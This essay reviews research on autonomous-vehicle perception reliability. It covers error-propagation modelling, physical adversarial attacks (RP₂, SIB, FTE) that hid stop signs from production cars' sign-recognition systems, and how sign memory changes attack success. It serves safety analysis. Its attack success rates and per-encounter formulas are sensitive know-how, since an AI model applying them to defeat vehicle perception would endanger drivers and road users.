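*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests its method numerically with μ = 0.5, α = β = 0.3, and each detector making 0.2 errors per unit of time. If that unit is a second, a single detection error raises the localisation error rate from 0.5 to 0.59 per second. The rate falls to 0.55 after two seconds and to about 0.50 after ten. Ten detection errors one second apart raise the rate to 0.83 just after the tenth,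 because their effects overlap.

In the long run, the two detectors' 0.4 errors per second add 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 localisation errors per second, bringing the total to 0.62, so about one localisation error in five starts in the detectors. The data don't show which ones, but the model gives a probability for each. Just after the burst of ten, triggered errors account for 0.33 per second of the total rate of 0.83, so a localisation error at that moment has a 40% chance of having started in the detectors.

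On 100 simulated datasets, each 5,000 time units long, the standard fitting method recovered all the parameters to within 5% on average.

### What the better predictions depend on

Zheng and colleagues report that the triggering model predicted the number of errors more accurately than Poisson models did, but they show this only in a plot. The 2026 paper repeats the experiment with 200-second scenarios, each simulated 30 times. The team fitted each model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20, and they also present these results as a plot. They took the injection probabilities from published tests of detectors in bad weather. In fog, for example, the probability was 60% for both detectors, and in snow it was 40% for the camera detector and 25% for the lidar detector.

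The triggering model did about as well as the Poisson models in constant weather and clearly better in intermittent weather. Pan, Hong and Xie attribute the advantage to dependence between modules, which a set of separate Poisson models leaves out. That is probably right, but the size of the advantage may depend largely on the timing of the injections.

As an invented example, suppose that μ = 0.5 and α = β = 0.3, as before, and that the detectors together make four errors a second in fog and none in clear air. Localisation errors then occur at 0.5 per second in clear air and 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.7 per second in steady fog. If the fog never lifts, a constant-rate Poisson model fitted to the first 180 seconds correctly forecasts about 34 errors for the last 20.

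In the intermittent scenarios, the team injected errors from second 50 to second 100 and from second 150 to the end. On that schedule, fog covers only 80 of the first 180 seconds. The Poisson model averages over the periods with and without fog and forecasts about 20 errors, although the expected number is still 34.

The triggering model correctly forecasts 34 only if it receives the detection errors from the last 20 seconds as they happen. If it receives only the errors up to second 180, the triggered part dies away and the forecast drops to 14, which is further off than the Poisson model's. The published formula adds up every detection error before time t, including those inside the forecast period, and Pan, Zhang and colleagues do not make clear whether they used these. If they did, the experiment shows that localisation errors closely follow detection errors, but not that anyone could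 have forecast them 20 seconds ahead. A car on the road would also lack the data, because engineers need a simulator to know the position of every object and so recognise each missed detection at once.

The additive formula also can't represent the backup that a second sensor is supposed to provide, and this weakness matters more for safety. Suppose localisation fails when, and only when, both detectors miss the same car. In the model, two detection errors still trigger the same expected number of localisation errors whether they coincide or happen a minute apart.

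The team also assumes that the two detectors err independently of each other in any given weather. With the probabilities for fog, both would be wrong 36% of the time. Something that hid a car from both sensors at once could raise this to 60% without changing either detector's own error rate.

### Attacks on sign recognition in production cars

The injected errors imitated weather, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested deliberate attacks on commercially available cars. They list five models from 2023 and 2024 (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not disclose which four they tested. One of the four displayed only stop signs to the driver, two displayed only speed limits, and one displayed both.

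The road tests used hiding attacks, which alter a real sign so that the system fails to detect it. The team reproduced three published attacks, each in two versions. These were developed on public detectors because manufacturers keep their networks secret. With five pairings of car and sign, this made 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed-limit sign.

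Every car displayed the unaltered signs in every run. Two of the 30 attack combinations succeeded (6.67%). The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for the same attacks when they transferred from one academic detector to another.

The transfer rates reported in academic studies were also poor predictors of which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, while the attack with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

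Both successful attacks were against stop signs on the same car, the one that displayed both kinds of sign. Each worked in all three runs, while the other four alterations of a stop sign never worked on that car. If the six successful runs had fallen at random among the 90, the chance of their filling exactly two combinations of car, sign and attack would be about 7 in 10 million. The outcome depended on the combination and did not visibly vary between repeated runs. The 6.67% success rate is therefore not the risk that any particular driver faces at an altered sign.

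An attack that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts every car sold by all five brands they list. They tested four of those brands, which account for between 19% and 30%, depending on which one they left out, and different models of one brand may use different systems.

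### Systems that remember a sign

While investigating why the attacks did so badly, the team found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is gone. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. In every run, three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these systems kept it until the car had passed the sign's position, however long that took.

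Such a memory changes what an attack has to achieve. Divide the approach to a sign into m stretches, each just long enough for the system to detect and store the sign. If a sign is detectable over a distance d, the car's speed is v and storing takes a time t, then m = d/(vt). To hide a sign, the attack must succeed in every stretch. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. With a success probability f in each stretch, Wang and colleagues calculate

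hiding succeeds with probability fᵐ

a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

At f = 50% and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds in 3.1% of encounters and an appearing attack in 96.9%. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

They modified these formulas to let f vary with distance, then applied them to stop signs photographed outdoors and tested on academic detectors. The three hiding attacks are RP₂, SIB and FTE. In the table, "known network" means the attacker had full access to the detector, and the transfer columns show averages over six other detectors.

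| Attack | Known network, per frame | Known network, per encounter | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

In the RP₂ row, transfer lowers the success rate per frame but raises it per encounter because of how the successes are spread. Against the known network, RP₂ worked on every frame beyond 25 metres but on only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the system still had a good chance to detect the sign. By contrast, an attack that always fooled one detector in six and never fooled the others would score 17% on both measures.

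Counting successes per encounter instead of per frame can also reverse which attack appears more effective. With a known network, SIB's hiding attack succeeded about three times as often per frame as the appearing attack from the same developers. Per encounter, however, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%.

These encounter rates are rough because nobody outside the manufacturers knows the storage time t. The experiments showed only that one second is enough, so the team averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. If a sign is detectable over 30 metres, the car is travelling at 25 mph and f is 90%, the hiding attack would succeed in 75% of encounters with t at 1 second, but in only 0.35% with t at 0.05 seconds.

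Speed has a similar effect. At 5 mph, the speed used in the car-park tests, and with a storage time of one second, the same attack would succeed in only 24% of encounters, because a slow approach gives the system more chances. The low success rate in the car park may therefore understate the danger at road speed, although motion could also weaken an attack in ways the formula leaves out.

Memory may not explain much about why the attacks failed. The car that was vulnerable to two attacks remembered stop signs. The other car that displayed stop signs did not remember them, yet all six attacks on it failed, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Two cars are too few to refute the theory, but differences between their detectors must have mattered at least as much as memory. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor.

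### Isolated errors and persistent ones

These formulas assume independent stretches, but an altered sign looks much the same in all of them. If an attack works in every stretch or in none, the rate per encounter equals the rate per stretch. The invented rates below show both cases for a system that remembers signs and has five chances to detect each one.

| Error | Rate per stretch | Per encounter, if stretches are independent | Per encounter, if all five go the same way |
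|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an ordinary sign | 10% | 0.001% | 10% |
| Misses an altered sign | 80% | 33% | 80% |
| Reports a false sign by chance | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Reports a false sign under attack | 50% | 97% | 50% |

Memory almost eliminates missed signs when errors are isolated, but it helps little when one cause makes every stretch fail. It makes false signs worse, because a stray detection that would have vanished in the next frame stays on the display until the car has passed the spot, and independent errors accumulate. The triggering model assumes that an error's influence always fades with time, so it would not fit such a system.

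The rule for combining frames thus affects the system's failure rate as much as the network's accuracy does. Pai's rule of 6 detections in 12 frames requires more evidence to confirm a sign, so it would suppress stray false signs better but make it easier for an attacker to hide a real one.

The effect of a misread sign, such as a limit of 30 read as 80, also depends on whether the system keeps its first reading or replaces it with later ones. Suppose an attack always works from far away and never works close up. If the system keeps its first reading, the driver sees the wrong limit at every encounter. If it updates the reading, the driver always sees the right limit by the time it applies. Wang and colleagues raise this question but do not test it.

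### Why the demand should be an encounter

Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs in a year and its camera records 60 frames of each. Ten of the signs carry an alteration that makes the network misread every frame. The network also misreads a random 2% of ordinary frames, but the system needs only a few correctly read frames to recognise a sign.

The network misread 12,588 of 600,000 frames, or 2.1%. Of these errors, 11,988 were scattered and never caused the system to miss a sign. The system failed in ten of 10,000 encounters, or 0.1%, and the attack caused all ten failures. Halving the error rate on ordinary frames would reduce the overall per-frame error rate by almost half but leave the per-encounter failure rate unchanged.

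Counting frames also gives some encounters more weight than others for no good reason. If a car waits in traffic beside a sign for a minute and its camera records 20 frames a second, that encounter adds 1,200 frames to the total. Yet the driver needs to react to the sign only once, and such similar frames add little evidence.

To use encounters as demands, engineers have to state when an encounter begins, by when the system must react, and what counts as a correct reaction. The definition that Wang and colleagues used in the car park does all three, with a deadline for each kind of sign. However, it covers only what the display shows, and the tests did not measure whether a car or driver stopped. A driver may notice a stop sign that the car has missed, or may rely on the display and overlook the sign.

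Judging the consequences of perception errors requires a model of the driving as well. Piazzoni and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, find that the usual measures of perception have limitations when a car must base decisions on the results. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes how to include perception errors in an analysis of the whole driving system by representing the output of perception as the true surroundings plus an error. It concentrates on missed detections and measurement noise because these have major effects on safety.

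If a demand is defined as a whole encounter, the probability of failure on demand has a clear meaning, but encounters are still not always independent. If 1,000 cars of the vulnerable model passed a stop sign with one of the two alterations that worked, all 1,000 could miss the sign from that single cause. Because the four models reacted so differently, bounding the failure probability under attack also requires a separate set of staged encounters for each car model.
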